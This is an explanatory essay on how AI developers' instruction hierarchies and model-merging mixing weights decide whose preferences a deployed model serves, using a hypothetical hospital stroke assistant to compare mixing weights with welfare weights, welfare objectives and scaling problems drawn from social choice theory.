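OpenAI's rules resemble the three tiers, but they rank instructions instead of setting numerical ranges. The 2025 *Model Spec* puts "root" rules first, which nobody can override, followed by "system" rules, which only OpenAI can supply or change. The operator's instructions come next, then the user's. "Guidelines" come last, and even hints from the context can override them. For example, a user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing without having to mention it.

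OpenAI describes the result as a fairly small set of fixed rules with a larger set of defaults. Users can generally have the model insult them for fun, because the policy against abuse is a default, but they can't get its help making a bomb.

The current version of OpenAI's Model Spec dates from 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now need to use judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries, businesses direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the new text with the old and found the ranking essentially unchanged.

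Two of the changes affect who controls what. OpenAI dropped most of its detailed rules on style, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) reports that it wants style to depend more on what users prefer. OpenAI also moved a principle about controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, where a user can explicitly set it aside. Side effects, such as an email the model sends or a file it deletes along the way, can easily affect people other than the user. Mowshowitz regrets this second change, but reports an AI model's assessment that it does not change what users can do in practice.

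Also under the new text, a model may point out that a user might later regret sending an angry email, but it shouldn't treat its prediction of what they will decide as their decision. A program that read a patient's face and quietly changed the weights would fit badly with that principle. The text describes intended behaviour, and KIberblick quotes OpenAI's admission that its models do not yet fully match it.

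Anthropic also distinguishes three parties, which it calls Claude's "principals": the company itself, the operators who build on its models, and the end users. The company can add guidelines on particular subjects, including medical advice, as long as they don't conflict with its constitution, the document that sets out the values and behaviour it wants from Claude. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in *Claude's Constitution* that the constitution plays a crucial role in training. Much of the balance between competing interests is therefore in place before an operator or user gives instructions.

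OpenAI's and Anthropic's rankings cover whose instructions the model should follow, not how much weight each group gets. A hospital could instruct the model to favour patients' views, and the model would probably try, but that isn't the same as setting the patients' share to 0.7. These documents give no sign that either company offers a control for setting such shares, though other developers may, and product settings change often.

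### When is a style setting really a group weight?

Developers may be more willing to hand over control of style than of values, but the same mechanism can control both. *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a research system in which the user sets a target between 0 and 1 for each of several attributes. A language model scores two candidate answers on those attributes, and the system picks the one closer to the targets. The attributes include verbosity and complexity in one version and are moral concerns such as care, fairness and authority in the other. Raising the verbosity target might lead the system to pick a longer limerick about trigonometry, while changing a moral target could affect whether it picks an answer saying that torture in the interest of national security is never justified or one saying that it is justified.

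Even the moral version doesn't specify whose interests count. A user can ask for a fairness level of 0.9, but two groups who both want fairness may still disagree about which answer is fair. A group weight resolves that disagreement by giving one group's judgement more influence.

OpenAI itself drew the line between style and values, and that line is also open to dispute. Mowshowitz points out that the material OpenAI retired as style guidance included "love humanity", which used to be a whole section, and objects that this is not just a matter of style.

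In the stroke example, a patient who adjusts the bluntness of the answers she reads is only choosing a style. But patients and clinicians disagree about how blunt answers should be, so a hospital that sets the tone for everyone is choosing between the two groups, even if the setting is labeled "tone" and doesn't mention either group.

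## Do the weights have the effect their setter intends?

Suppose a hospital wants patients and clinicians to count equally in its stroke assistant, which means giving them equal welfare weights, μ. It instead sets the mixing weight, λ, of each group's expert to one half. This can leave one group with much less than an equal say, and the hospital couldn't tell from the weights alone.

### Equal shares, unequal say

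Rame and colleagues derive the relation between λ and μ in a simplified setting. They assume that each group's reward peaks at that group's own expert, θᵢ, and falls with the square of the merged model's distance from it:

Rᵢ(θ) = Rᵢ(θᵢ) − ηᵢ‖θ − θᵢ‖²

The number ηᵢ measures how steeply group i's reward falls as the model moves away from that group's expert. A group with a high η loses a lot even when the move is slight.

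The best model for a given set of welfare weights is the one that maximises Σ μᵢRᵢ(θ). At the maximum, the slope of this sum is zero. After dividing out a factor of −2, that means:

Σ μᵢηᵢ(θ − θᵢ) = 0

Solving for θ gives:

θ = Σ μᵢηᵢθᵢ / Σ μᵢηᵢ

The best model is therefore a weighted average of the experts, and merging can produce it exactly. But each expert's share has to be proportional to μᵢηᵢ, not μᵢ alone. This follows from Rame and colleagues' Lemma 2.

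An invented example shows how much difference η can make. The clinicians' expert and the patients' expert are one unit apart, and each group's reward peaks at 4. Clinicians have η = 1 and patients have η = 4. If the patients' expert has a mixing weight of x, the merged model is x units from the clinicians' expert and 1 − x from the patients', so the clinicians' reward is 4 − x² and the patients' is 4 − 4(1 − x)².

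| Mixing weights λ (clinicians, patients) | Clinicians' reward | Patients' reward | Welfare weights μ that this merge serves best |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0.2) | 3.96 | 1.44 | (0.94, 0.06) |
| (0.5, 0.5) | 3.75 | 3.00 | (0.8, 0.2) |
| (0.2, 0.8) | 3.36 | 3.84 | (0.5, 0.5) |

The last column inverts the rule by dividing each λ by the group's η and rescaling the results to sum to one. Equal welfare weights require λ = (0.2, 0.8). A hospital that chooses (0.5, 0.5) gets the best model for somebody who cares four times as much about clinicians' rewards as about patients'. The error grows if the hospital wants to favour clinicians by four to one and enters (0.8, 0.2), because it then gets the best model for somebody who favours them by sixteen to one.

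Patients may or may not deserve the larger share. Their high η could mean that they are much worse off when answers stray from what they want, or only that their reward model uses a wider range of numbers. Multiplying every patient score by four would raise η from 1 to 4 without changing anyone's preferences, so a group might gain a larger share by inflating its scores.

The hospital could correct for η without inspecting any parameters. With two experts, ηᵢ times the squared distance between them is the amount that group i's reward falls when the other group's expert replaces its own. In the example, the reward falls by 1 for the clinicians and 4 for the patients. The hospital can therefore estimate the right λ for a chosen μ from four test scores, one for each expert on each reward. The estimate is accurate only if rewards fall as assumed, but it takes far less work than training another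 model.

### When no single λ is right

Lemma 2 also requires each group's reward to fall equally fast in every direction, which is unlikely in real networks. Patients' reward might be more sensitive to the parameters that affect tone, and clinicians' reward to those that affect how the model states a risk. Each parameter would then have its own best mixing weight, and a single λ for the whole model would be a compromise among them.

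Rame and colleagues put an upper limit on the loss from this compromise for two groups. The limit depends on M, the largest ratio between the steepness of the two groups' rewards in any direction. Suppose each expert scores 1 on its own group's reward and 0 on the other's, and the groups have equal welfare weights. The best merge scores 0.75 on the weighted sum of rewards. If M is 2, no model could score above 0.78, so merging loses at most 0.03. If M is 10, no model could score above 0.92, so merging loses at most 0.17. These worst-case limits still assume that rewards fall quadratically.

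Merging methods that give each parameter its own weight could recover some of this loss, but Rame and colleagues note that the necessary estimates are hard to compute for models with billions of parameters. With such a method, the hospital would also no longer have a single weight for each group to publish.

The same λ can produce different merged models in different software. Developers often fine-tune only a small add-on to the model, called a LoRA adapter, which consists of pairs of matrices that the software multiplies together. To merge two adapters, a program can average the matrices before multiplying them, or it can average the products. If the matrices were single numbers, with 1 and 1 in one expert and 3 and 3 in the other, an equal merge would give 2 × 2 = 4 by the first method and (1 + 9) / 2 = 5 by the second. Anyone who records the mixing weights would therefore need to record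 the merging method too.

A more basic problem is that averaging may not work if the experts differ too much. According to *Iterative Foundation Model Fine-Tuning on Multiple Rewards* (2025), merging such experts can produce a model that performs poorly on every objective. The paper also argues that training on the combined reward may leave a model good at some objectives and bad at others, because it never specialises in any of them.

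*Merge and Guide* (2025) proposes merging models that were each trained on a blend of both rewards, such as 60% of one and 40% of the other. In its example, merging single-reward experts misses the best model for a given preference, while merging the blended models comes much closer. This fits Tsoi and Dönmez's more modest success with merging neighbouring compromises. But somebody has to choose the blends before training, which returns part of the decision to the developer, and none of the models trained on them would be a patients' expert or a clinicians' expert.

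### How close does merging come in practice?

In the 2023 experiments on summarising text, merging came close to training directly on weighted sums of the rewards. Rame and colleagues also trained models to caption photographs, with two measures of word overlap with human captions as rewards. The two approaches tied on this task, and setting λ equal to μ gave results close to the best available. That is direct evidence for treating λ and μ as interchangeable, but both rewards measured much the same thing.

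Merging did less well when the rewards conflicted. METEOR was an outlier among the captioning measures because training on it lowered the scores on the others. When it was one of the two rewards, training on weighted sums beat merging. Results also worsened in image generation when the researchers added a score for sexual or otherwise unsuitable content, which conflicted with image quality. This is a problem for using merging to settle disputes between groups, because the groups that most need an adjustable trade-off are those whose rewards conflict.

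A change in λ can also move a score in the opposite direction from the one expected. In another image experiment, Rame and colleagues merged experts trained on two aesthetic scores. Moving 10% or 20% of the weight from one expert to the other improved both scores, although one might have expected the score for the first expert's reward to fall. The researchers learned of this only by testing the merged models.

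Later work gives a better idea of how much the effect of the same λ can vary. *MapReduce LoRA* (2025) reports scores for image generators merged in different proportions. One expert, built on Stable Diffusion 3.5, was trained to draw legible text. With this expert at a weight of 0.6, the merged model kept 79% of the improvement in text score. With an expert trained on predicted human preferences at the same weight, the merged model kept only 60% of that expert's improvement. In both merges, the other 0.4 went to an expert trained to include the requested objects. Scores mostly changed smoothly with the weights, so the setting could be adjusted gradually, but a weight of 0.6 did not guarantee 60% of the benefit.

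Equal weights can have even more uneven effects. In *ACLArena*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained an eight-billion-parameter model in four successive stages, saved a version after each, and averaged the four versions with equal weights. The table compares the merged model with the untrained model and with the version saved just after the relevant stage.

| Skill tested | Before training | After its own stage | Equal merge | Share of gain kept |
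|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contest mathematics | 6.5 | 25.8 | 14.8 | 43% |
| Questions requiring search | 13.3 | 45.2 | 39.0 | 81% |
| Retail customer service | 3.5 | 34.0 | 11.8 | 27% |
| Following instructions | 46.0 | 84.8 | 74.6 | 74% |

Each version had a weight of 0.25, yet the merge kept between 27% and 81% of the gains. The gains were in skills rather than group preferences, and each version inherited some of what the previous ones had learned, which makes the shares harder to interpret. But inheritance doesn't explain the weak result on customer service, because two of the four versions were good at it. The final version still scored 29.6 on that test.

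The best λ may also depend on what the user asks. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) says preferences are "rarely optimal" when used directly as mixing weights, and gives the example of a user who values helpfulness and harmlessness equally. If the request is innocent, almost any answer will be harmless, so the helpfulness expert can have a larger share. A risky request needs more weight on the harmlessness expert. To measure what a fixed λ loses, the researchers tried many mixing weights on every prompt and kept whichever scored best. A deployed system would have to generate and score many answers to choose this way, so the comparison shows the room for improvement rather than a practical alternative.

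The same would apply to the stroke assistant. Patients and clinicians probably agree about how to answer questions on clinic opening hours, but may disagree sharply about how to answer questions on the risk of dying. A λ that gives both groups an equal say on average might still favour clinicians on the questions where the groups disagree most.

### Can software infer the weights from people's choices?

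One way to avoid the problem is to infer weights from people's choices instead of asking for numbers. Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) do this in *The Missing Coefficients* by showing people pairs of outputs, and then use the inferred weights to merge experts. They call the method Bayesian Pairwise Merging.

There were three libraries of experts, each built on a different small model. The library for summarising radiology reports had 29 experts, the one for captioning images had 21 and the one for writing stories had 16. Each expert was trained on a single measure, such as readability, clinical accuracy or quality of dialogue. The weights to be inferred therefore represent one person's priorities among these qualities. They have the same role as μ, but they don't represent how much different people should count.

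For each pair, the software scores both outputs on every measure and puts the scores on a common scale. It then divides the differences by the largest one, so that they all lie between −1 and 1. If w is the list of the person's weights and d the list of differences, the method assumes that the person picks the first output with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−w·d / τ))

where a smaller τ means more consistent choices. For example, a patient might give gentleness a weight of 0.7 and completeness 0.3. If the first answer is gentler by 1 and less complete by 0.5, w·d is 0.7 − 0.15 = 0.55. With τ at 0.5, the patient would pick that answer about 75% of the time.

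The software infers the weights from the choices. It starts with a distribution of possible weights centred on equality, assigns higher probability to those that make the observed choices likely, and uses the resulting average as λ. Before anyone has made a choice, the method therefore gives every expert an equal share.

Almost all the people in the experiments were simulated. Shen and colleagues gave a language model a persona description and had it choose between outputs. One persona was a ward clinician who disliked omissions, and another was an emergency doctor who wanted the urgent conclusion first and as briefly as possible. There were six personas for radiology, six for captions and seven for stories. The merging software received the choices but not the descriptions. The same simulated personas then judged the merged models on new material, comparing them with an equal-weight merge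 of all the experts.

| Task | Wins after 100 choices | Wins after 500 choices | After 500 choices, with undecided verdicts as half a win |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiology summaries | 91.7% | 88.4% | 74.0% |
| Image captions | 77.1% | 78.7% | 73.9% |
| Stories | 64.3% | 76.1% | 66.4% |

The first two columns leave out ties and cases in which the judge's verdict changed when the order of the outputs was swapped. Such reversals made up 35% of the radiology verdicts after 500 choices. The last column is therefore a fairer guide to how often a user would notice an improvement, and the inferred weights still do better there on all three tasks.

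The models also changed in the intended direction. Shen and colleagues had both personas in each of six pairs judge both of the pair's models, and every persona preferred its own. One of the researchers then tried the captioning system while playing a picture-book editor and a magazine editor, and preferred the matching model in 95% and 97% of decided comparisons. The researcher knew the hypothesis but not which model was which.

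The simulated preferences were sensitive to wording. When Shen and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions of the judges, the judges still preferred their matching models in only five of the six pairs. With its new description, the ward clinician preferred its own model in 34.5% of 119 decided comparisons with the emergency doctor's model.

### Are the inferred weights the right mixing weights?

Shen and colleagues acknowledge that using the inferred weights directly as λ assumes the weights describing a person's preferences are also the mixing weights that maximise that person's weighted reward. In Rame and colleagues' simplified setting, this is generally true only if every η is the same. Putting the scores on a common scale removes differences in units, but one reward may still fall faster than another as the model moves away from the corresponding expert.

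A direct test on captions counted against the assumption that the inferred weights are the best mixing weights. For each set of inferred weights, Shen and colleagues scored the 21 individual experts, the equal merge and 20 random merges, and picked the candidate with the highest weighted reward. They then compared it on fresh images with the merge that used the inferred weights as λ. The chosen candidate scored higher in 125 of 126 cases, which should hardly ever have happened if the assumption were true. It was always a single expert.

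Yet maximising the weighted reward did not please the personas either. On radiology summaries, after 100 choices, the merge's win rate against the equal merge was 53.5 percentage points higher than that of the candidate with the best weighted reward. After 500 choices, the gap was still 21.8 points. The comparison is loose because these tests used a different task from the captions, but it suggests that a weighted sum of automatic measures only partly captured the personas' preferences. Merging several experts may have worked better because it avoided pushing any one measure to an extreme.

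Other methods often did better than Bayesian Pairwise Merging with the same choices. After 100 choices, personas usually preferred a version without the initial lean towards equal weights, by 72% to 28% on radiology. They also preferred a version that allowed negative weights, which amounts to subtracting an expert, and chose it in 84% of decided comparisons on captions. Fine-tuning a separate model for each persona won 62% on radiology, 92% on captions and 64% on stories. With 500 choices, merging overtook the separate models on radiology and nearly matched them on stories, but remained far behind on captions.

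Shen and colleagues also tested whether merging models worked as well as training a new one with the same weights. They used the weights inferred for the ward clinician and the emergency doctor to combine the 29 radiology rewards, and trained a new model for each persona. Both personas preferred their new model to one trained with equal weights (98% and 85% of decided comparisons). The new model won 59% of comparisons with the merged model for the ward clinician and 49% for the emergency doctor.

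The 95% intervals for those last two figures run from 36% to 77% and from 42% to 56%. The ward clinician's interval is so wide that it probably rests on only about two dozen decided verdicts, out of 451 test reports. Merging may therefore be as good as retraining here, but for the ward clinician either method could also be clearly better. The experiment covers two simulated personas on one task, and it tests whether merging reproduces the effect of the weights, not whether the weights were right.

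The inferred weights were not very precise. When Shen and colleagues repeated the procedure with different samples of 100 choices from the same radiology persona, an average of about 23% of the total weight shifted between experts. With 500 choices, the average was about 12%. A hospital that published such weights to two decimal places would overstate their precision.

With fewer choices, the results depend even more on the starting assumptions. Ten comparisons can directly inform at most ten of the 28 independent ways in which 29 weights can vary. In simulations with ten choices, the method's 90% intervals contained the true values 88.9% of the time, while intervals based on the starting assumptions alone did so 89.8% of the time and were slightly narrower. When the researchers made the starting assumptions lean twice as strongly towards equality, coverage for the weights themselves fell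 to between 71% and 77%.

### Do people choose numbers that match what they want?

Even if software translated μ into λ perfectly, somebody setting the weights by hand would have to know the right μ. *Policy by Example* (Nadkarni, Jha and colleagues, 2017), a study of computer security, shows how this can go wrong. Eight graduate students who did research on security decided which data should be allowed to leave their phones. They labelled data with tags such as "work", "home" or "receipt", and said whether an app or cloud service could export data with each combination of tags. They supplied 246 combinations and made a decision on each for five policies.

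Software then predicted the students' decisions on new combinations by finding the most similar earlier examples. Tags with higher weights counted for more in judging similarity. The students sorted groups of tags by importance, starting from scratch or from an order the researchers provided, and the researchers converted each order into weights.

The software predicted 76% of the decisions correctly. Nadkarni and colleagues examined the 141 errors and attributed 79 of them to weights that contradicted the students' preferences. One student, for example, wanted "no work data to personal cloud" but had ranked work data below personal data. The software matched a scanned work document with personal documents that the student was happy to upload, and wrongly allowed the upload. When the researchers raised the weight for work above the weights for personal tags, the software predicted the decision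 correctly.

Correcting all the faulty weights raised accuracy to 89%. The researchers made these corrections after seeing which predictions had failed, so the improvement on new cases would probably be smaller. They also relied on the students' explanations to decide which weights were wrong. A faulty weight doesn't always cause a wrong prediction, so the proportion of faulty weights can't be calculated from the 79 errors.

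Seven of the eight students used one order of importance for all five policies, although they could have set a different one for each. They had considered how private each kind of data was, but how much that mattered depended on where the data was going. This caused at least 26 of the 79 errors. At least 14 others arose because the students had taken "important" to mean "confidential" when they set the order. In those cases, they turned out to want a high weight for something harmless, so that its presence would make export acceptable.

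Someone who gives patients a weight of 0.7 in the stroke assistant could be just as unclear about what it means. They might want answers that use patients' language, or that follow patients' wishes whenever those conflict with clinicians'. They might also be thinking of one kind of question and forget that the weight applies to all the others. The security study had few participants and dealt with weights on data tags, so it can't show how common such misunderstandings would be. But its participants were experts deciding about their own data, and ordinary users setting weights between groups would have a less familiar task.

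People's preferences can also change after they set the weights. Nadkarni and colleagues traced 30 of the 141 errors to changes of mind that the students confirmed. One student had treated school data and work data differently, but then took a job at the school. Weights left in place for months would therefore need checking, even if they were accurate at the start.

Nadkarni and colleagues suggest, without testing it, that sliders might make it easier for people without security training to set weights. They did test a way to help the students find mistakes in their decisions. The students found 16 errors by reading through their own lists, and another 80 after the software pointed out decisions that seemed inconsistent with similar ones. A hospital could do something similar by merging the experts at the weights a patient panel has chosen, showing the panel the resulting answers, and asking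 about any that conflict with its earlier choices.

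## Does the merged model still serve an agreed welfare objective?

Suppose the patients and clinicians agree on a welfare objective for the stroke assistant before deployment and leave only λ to the hospital. The hospital could easily defeat the agreement by accident if it picks the wrong values, as the two-expert example shows. If x is the mixing weight of the patients' expert, the clinicians' reward is 4 − x² and the patients' is 4 − 4(1 − x)².

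### Three objectives, three sets of weights

The equal-weighted sum is highest at x = 0.8, where a small increase in x lowers the clinicians' reward by as much as it raises the patients'. The Nash product, measured from zero, is highest at about x = 0.78, where a small increase lowers the clinicians' reward by the same percentage as it raises the patients'. The maximin solution is where the two rewards are equal, because moving x in either direction would push one group's reward below the other's. That gives x² = 4(1 − x)², so x = 2/3.

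| Merge | λ (clinicians, patients) | Clinicians' reward | Patients' reward | Sum | Product | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best for the sum | (0.2, 0.8) | 3.36 | 3.84 | 7.20 | 12.90 | 3.36 |
| Best for the product | (0.22, 0.78) | 3.39 | 3.81 | 7.20 | 12.91 | 3.39 |
| Best for maximin | (1/3, 2/3) | 3.56 | 3.56 | 7.11 | 12.64 | 3.56 |
| Even split | (0.5, 0.5) | 3.75 | 3.00 | 6.75 | 11.25 | 3.00 |

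The even split ranks last on all three measures, so a hospital that chose it as a neutral compromise would get the worst result whichever objective the groups had agreed on.

The other three merges are close together. A merge with x = 0.7 would achieve at least 98% of the best possible value on every measure, so the groups here could disagree about the objective and still agree on a blend. Kim, Moondra and colleagues (2025) search for such compromises systematically in *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier*. They use a family of objectives with one adjustable number, p. The objective is the average reward at p = 1 and the Nash rule at p = 0, and it approaches maximin as p falls towards minus infinity. Their algorithm builds a small set of policies that contains, for every p, at least one policy achieving a chosen fraction of the best value. For a health programme deciding which participants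 to contact, three policies were enough when that fraction was 60%, which is a fairly loose guarantee. They also warn that a small change in p can sometimes produce a very different policy, so the best policies for different objectives may not always be as similar as they are here.

### Reading the welfare weights back

The even split maximises a weighted sum, but not the agreed one. In the simplified setting of Rame and colleagues, dividing each λᵢ by ηᵢ and rescaling recovers the welfare weights, which are (0.8, 0.2) for the even split, (0.53, 0.47) for the Nash merge and (2/3, 1/3) for the maximin merge.

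An auditor could get the same information without knowing η by testing two nearby blends. Moving x from 0.49 to 0.51 lowers clinicians' reward by 0.02 and raises patients' reward by 0.08. If the hospital knows this and prefers to stay at 0.5, it values a point of clinicians' reward about four times as highly as a point of patients'. Around x = 0.8, a step of the same size lowers clinicians' reward by 0.032 and raises patients' by 0.032, so the blend is consistent with counting the groups equally. This test doesn't require rewards to fall quadratically. If both rewards rise when λ changes, no set of positive welfare weights can justify the current blend.

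But the implied weights don't identify the rule behind them. A hospital following maximin and a hospital maximising a weighted sum with μ = (2/3, 1/3) would choose the same merge today. If the developer then improved the experts so that the patients' reward rose by 1 at every x, the two hospitals would choose different merges. The weighted sum would still peak at x = 2/3, because the trade-off between the groups is unchanged. Maximin would now require x = 0.45, because patients would be the better-off group at the old setting. An auditor trying to identify the hospital's objective would therefore learn more from how it changes λ over time than from any single value.

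### Searching for the agreed objective

The merged model can still serve a welfare objective the groups have agreed on, even if λ is chosen at deployment. The objective is a function W(R₁, ..., R_N) of the groups' rewards, such as their sum, their product or the lowest reward. In their selection phase, Rame and colleagues search for the λ that maximises one user's reward. The operator can instead search for the λ that maximises W, calculated from each group's average reward over the test prompts.

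With eleven blends in steps of 0.1, the search would pick x = 0.8 for both the sum and the product. For maximin it would pick x = 0.7, where the lowest reward is 3.51, compared with 3.56 at the exact optimum. The hospital would not need a formula to convert μ into λ. Steps of 0.1 produce 66 blends for three groups and 1,001 for five, so as groups are added, random sampling soon becomes more practical than trying every blend.

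The groups must also decide whether W applies to average rewards or to each answer. Suppose one blend scores 4 for clinicians and 2 for patients on one question, and the reverse on another. A second blend scores 2.5 for both groups on both questions. If the hospital applies maximin to each group's average, the first blend wins, by 3 to 2.5. If it takes the lowest reward on each answer and then averages, the second blend wins, by 2.5 to 2. Kim and colleagues note that averaging first suits policies that run many times, while the second method suits cases where a single outcome matters most. A patient who asks one frightening question and never comes back might reasonably prefer the second method.

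In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) test a more efficient search. They set a target level for the agreed objective and start with equal weights on the experts. In each round they combine the experts, estimate the average rewards from 100 samples, and find the nearest combination of rewards that would meet the target. They then shift the weights towards the rewards that fall short. Seven rounds were enough in their experiments. They used Shi and colleagues' method to combine the experts' predictions instead of merging parameters, but the same loop could choose λ for merged models.

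Their experts were trained for harmlessness, helpfulness or humour, and the objective lay halfway between the plain sum and the Nash rule (p = 0.5). For harmlessness and helpfulness, the searched combinations were on average 0.11 from the target across five settings of the objective's weights, compared with 0.59 for Shi and colleagues' method without the search and 0.72 for rewarded soups. For harmlessness and humour, the three distances were much closer together, at 0.50, 0.55 and 0.63 respectively. The comparison with Shi and colleagues' method is more informative because both versions combine the experts in the same way. The other two methods apparently used the objective's weights directly, so the results show the effect of skipping the search rather than a flaw in merging itself.

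### What the search needs

Someone has to keep the reward models after training and let the operator use them. A hospital that receives only the two expert models can mix them in any proportion but can't calculate W for any of the mixtures. The hospital also needs a separate score for each group. Wu and Bodhwani give an example in which 80% of one group and 20% of another prefer option A, but a model estimates 20% for the first group and 80% for the second. If the groups are equally large, the model matches the overall 50–50 split but is wrong about each group by 60 percentage points, so a test against pooled opinion would miss the error.

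The test prompts have to resemble the questions that the assistant will get. If most of them are about clinic opening hours, the hospital will learn little from the search about questions on which patients and clinicians disagree. The hospital also needs enough prompts. If a reward typically varies by about 1 from one answer to the next, its average over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.1, so the hospital would struggle to tell an average of 3.36 from one of 3.39.

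The hospital would have to search again whenever the model or its use changes. In the update described above, leaving λ at (1/3, 2/3) would keep the clinicians' reward at 3.56, while a new search for maximin would raise the lowest reward to 3.80. Even a change in how the software generates text can matter. Tsoi and Dönmez applied settings that discourage repetition to models they had already trained. On the models trained with GPT-4's ratings, answers became 59% shorter on average and both scores rose by 0.10 to 0.15. Training one of their other models on human ratings of helpfulness and correctness had raised its two scores by only 0.08 and 0.07. They conclude that an objective weight does not guarantee a result.

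Finally, the operator must be bound to use the result, because a hospital could find the agreed λ and then enter another one. A permitted range isn't enough by itself. A seemingly balanced range of 0.4 to 0.6 for the patients' expert, for example, would rule out the best merge for all three objectives. Binding the hospital to a written objective, a set of prompts and a schedule for repeating the search would be safer, because the groups could then rerun the search and check the answer. Even then, the search covers only one deployment, and several hospitals using different weights raise a further problem.

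### The best merge and the best model

A successful search finds the best blend of the experts, which may not be the best possible model. In the simplified setting the two are the same, because every Pareto-optimal model lies on the line between the experts, but this isn't guaranteed for real networks. If direct training for maximin could give both groups a reward of 3.7, the search would still return a blend with a reward of 3.56, and its results would not show that 3.7 was possible.

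In five of ten comparisons, Tsoi and Dönmez found no statistically detectable difference between their merged models and models trained directly for the same balance, though this doesn't prove the models were equivalent. When helpfulness had a weight of 0.9 and harmlessness 0.1, the merged model fell well short of the directly trained one on helpfulness. They calculated the mixing weights by interpolation, without evaluating the target objective. Searching over the mixing weights would correct that part of the problem, but the search would still be limited to models on the same interpolation line.

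Xiong and Singh also compared their search with training directly for maximin. For harmlessness and helpfulness, the lowest reward was 0.03 with the search and −0.14 with direct training. For harmlessness and humour, it was 1.10 with the search and 1.15 with direct training. Xiong and Singh describe their results as better overall, but by the measure they chose, each method did better in one of the two comparisons. So restricting the search to combinations of existing experts may do little harm in practice, and direct training doesn't always find the better model.

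### Why a sum, and on what scale?

The best-known argument for choosing a weighted sum comes from the economist John Harsanyi, who published it in 1955. It concerns gambles, or outcomes that occur with known probabilities. Harsanyi assumed that each person ranks gambles by expected utility, meaning the average of their utility over the possible outcomes, and that a planner acting for society does the same with a utility of its own. He added one link between them: if everybody is indifferent between two gambles, so is the planner. These assumptions imply that the planner's utility must have the form

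u₀(x) = Σ aᵢuᵢ(x) + b

where uᵢ is person i's utility and the aᵢ are fixed weights. A stronger link, under which the planner also follows any unanimous preference, rules out negative weights. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) includes a recent proof. The intuition is that the planner's utility can depend only on everybody else's, and since all of them are averages over the same probabilities, the relation between them has to be linear.

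A planner that uses maximin instead of a weighted sum can overrule a preference that every group shares. Suppose a coin toss decides between an outcome worth 4 to clinicians and 0 to patients, and one worth 0 to clinicians and 4 to patients. Each group expects 2, so both prefer the toss to a certain 1.5 each. But a maximin planner ranks the certain 1.5 above either outcome of the toss, because each leaves one group with 0. If the planner also follows expected-utility theory, it must rank the certain 1.5 above the toss itself. People who care about how evenly rewards are shared may accept this, or may deny that the planner should follow expected-utility theory. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) proves that small departures from the theorem's unanimity condition still leave the planner close to a weighted sum.

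Harsanyi's theorem doesn't determine the weights. *Measure of Morality* (2025) explains that a person's preferences among gambles fix their utility only up to a choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Doubling a person's utilities and halving their weight leaves the planner's ranking unchanged, so "equal weights" has no meaning until somebody fixes the scales. *Welfarist Control Design* (2026) describes this as the point where comparisons between people enter. Maximin needs comparisons too. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) contrasts Harsanyi, who needed to compare the size of people's gains and losses, with Rawls, who needed to compare only who was worse off. Each thought that rational people would agree to his rule, but their rules differed.

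Changing the patients' scale in the two-expert example shows how much this matters. The table gives the best mixing weight for the patients' expert under each objective.

| Patients' scores | Sum | Product | Maximin |
|---|---|---|---|
| As given | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.67 |
| Doubled | 0.89 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| Raised by 1 | 0.80 | 0.74 | 0.45 |

Patients' preferences are the same in every row. Doubling their scores increases their share under the sum, but cuts it by more than half under maximin because they now appear better off. Under the product, doubling the scores doesn't change their share, but adding a point does.

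Rewards learned from preference comparisons may not be comparable across groups. A common training method, which Xiong and Singh also assume, sets the probability that a group prefers one answer to another at 1 / (1 + exp(−d)), where d is the difference between the answers' rewards. If 73% of clinicians prefer the first answer, d is about 1. If 88% of patients prefer it, d is about 2. The difference is twice as large for patients, but perhaps only because they agree with each other more, not because any of them cares more. Comparisons also determine only the differences between rewards, so they don't fix a zero point. Xiong and Singh address this by assuming that the average reward of some baseline model is known. Maximin and the Nash rule both need an assumption of this kind.

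One remedy is to rescale each reward so that a group scores 0 with the other group's expert and 1 with its own. The clinicians' reward becomes 1 − x² and the patients' becomes 1 − (1 − x)². These are mirror images, so the even split, which failed every objective on the original scale, is now best for the sum, the product and maximin. Economists call adding up utilities scaled from 0 to 1 relative utilitarianism. It is a reasonable convention, but it treats the clinicians' loss of 1 point and the patients' loss of 4 as equal by definition. If the original numbers did measure how badly each group fares, rescaling discards that information.

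Caradonna and Raines (2026), in *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, ask when such scales can be compared without a value judgement. They require a common yardstick, meaning a change that adds the same amount to everybody's utility whatever the starting outcome. Extra time with a nurse might be a yardstick for the stroke assistant, if each additional minute always added the same amount to both groups' rewards. Caradonna and Raines show that, when people rank gambles by expected utility, Harsanyi's sum, relative utilitarianism and the Nash rule can all be written as sums of comparable utilities and differ only in the yardstick. But several yardsticks may qualify, and choosing among them still takes an economic or moral argument. An agreement to "maximise the sum" is therefore incomplete unless the groups also agree how to measure each reward.

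### Ranking models instead of adding scores

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) avoids the problem by using only each person's ranking of the possible policies. There are infinitely many policies, so the paper represents each one as a point in a space, based on how often it takes each action in each situation. A policy's standing with a person is the share of the space's volume taken up by policies the person likes no better than that one. Doubling the person's rewards, or adding a constant to them, leaves this share unchanged.

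Familiar voting rules can then be applied to policies. The Borda rule picks the policy with the highest total of these shares. Under the proportional veto, a coalition with 60% of the people can block a policy if all its members prefer the same slightly more than 40% of the space to it. "Max-quantile" maximizes the lowest share, like maximin applied to rankings. Alamdari and colleagues prove that some policy always gives everybody a share of at least 1/e, or about 37%, and that no higher guarantee is possible in general.

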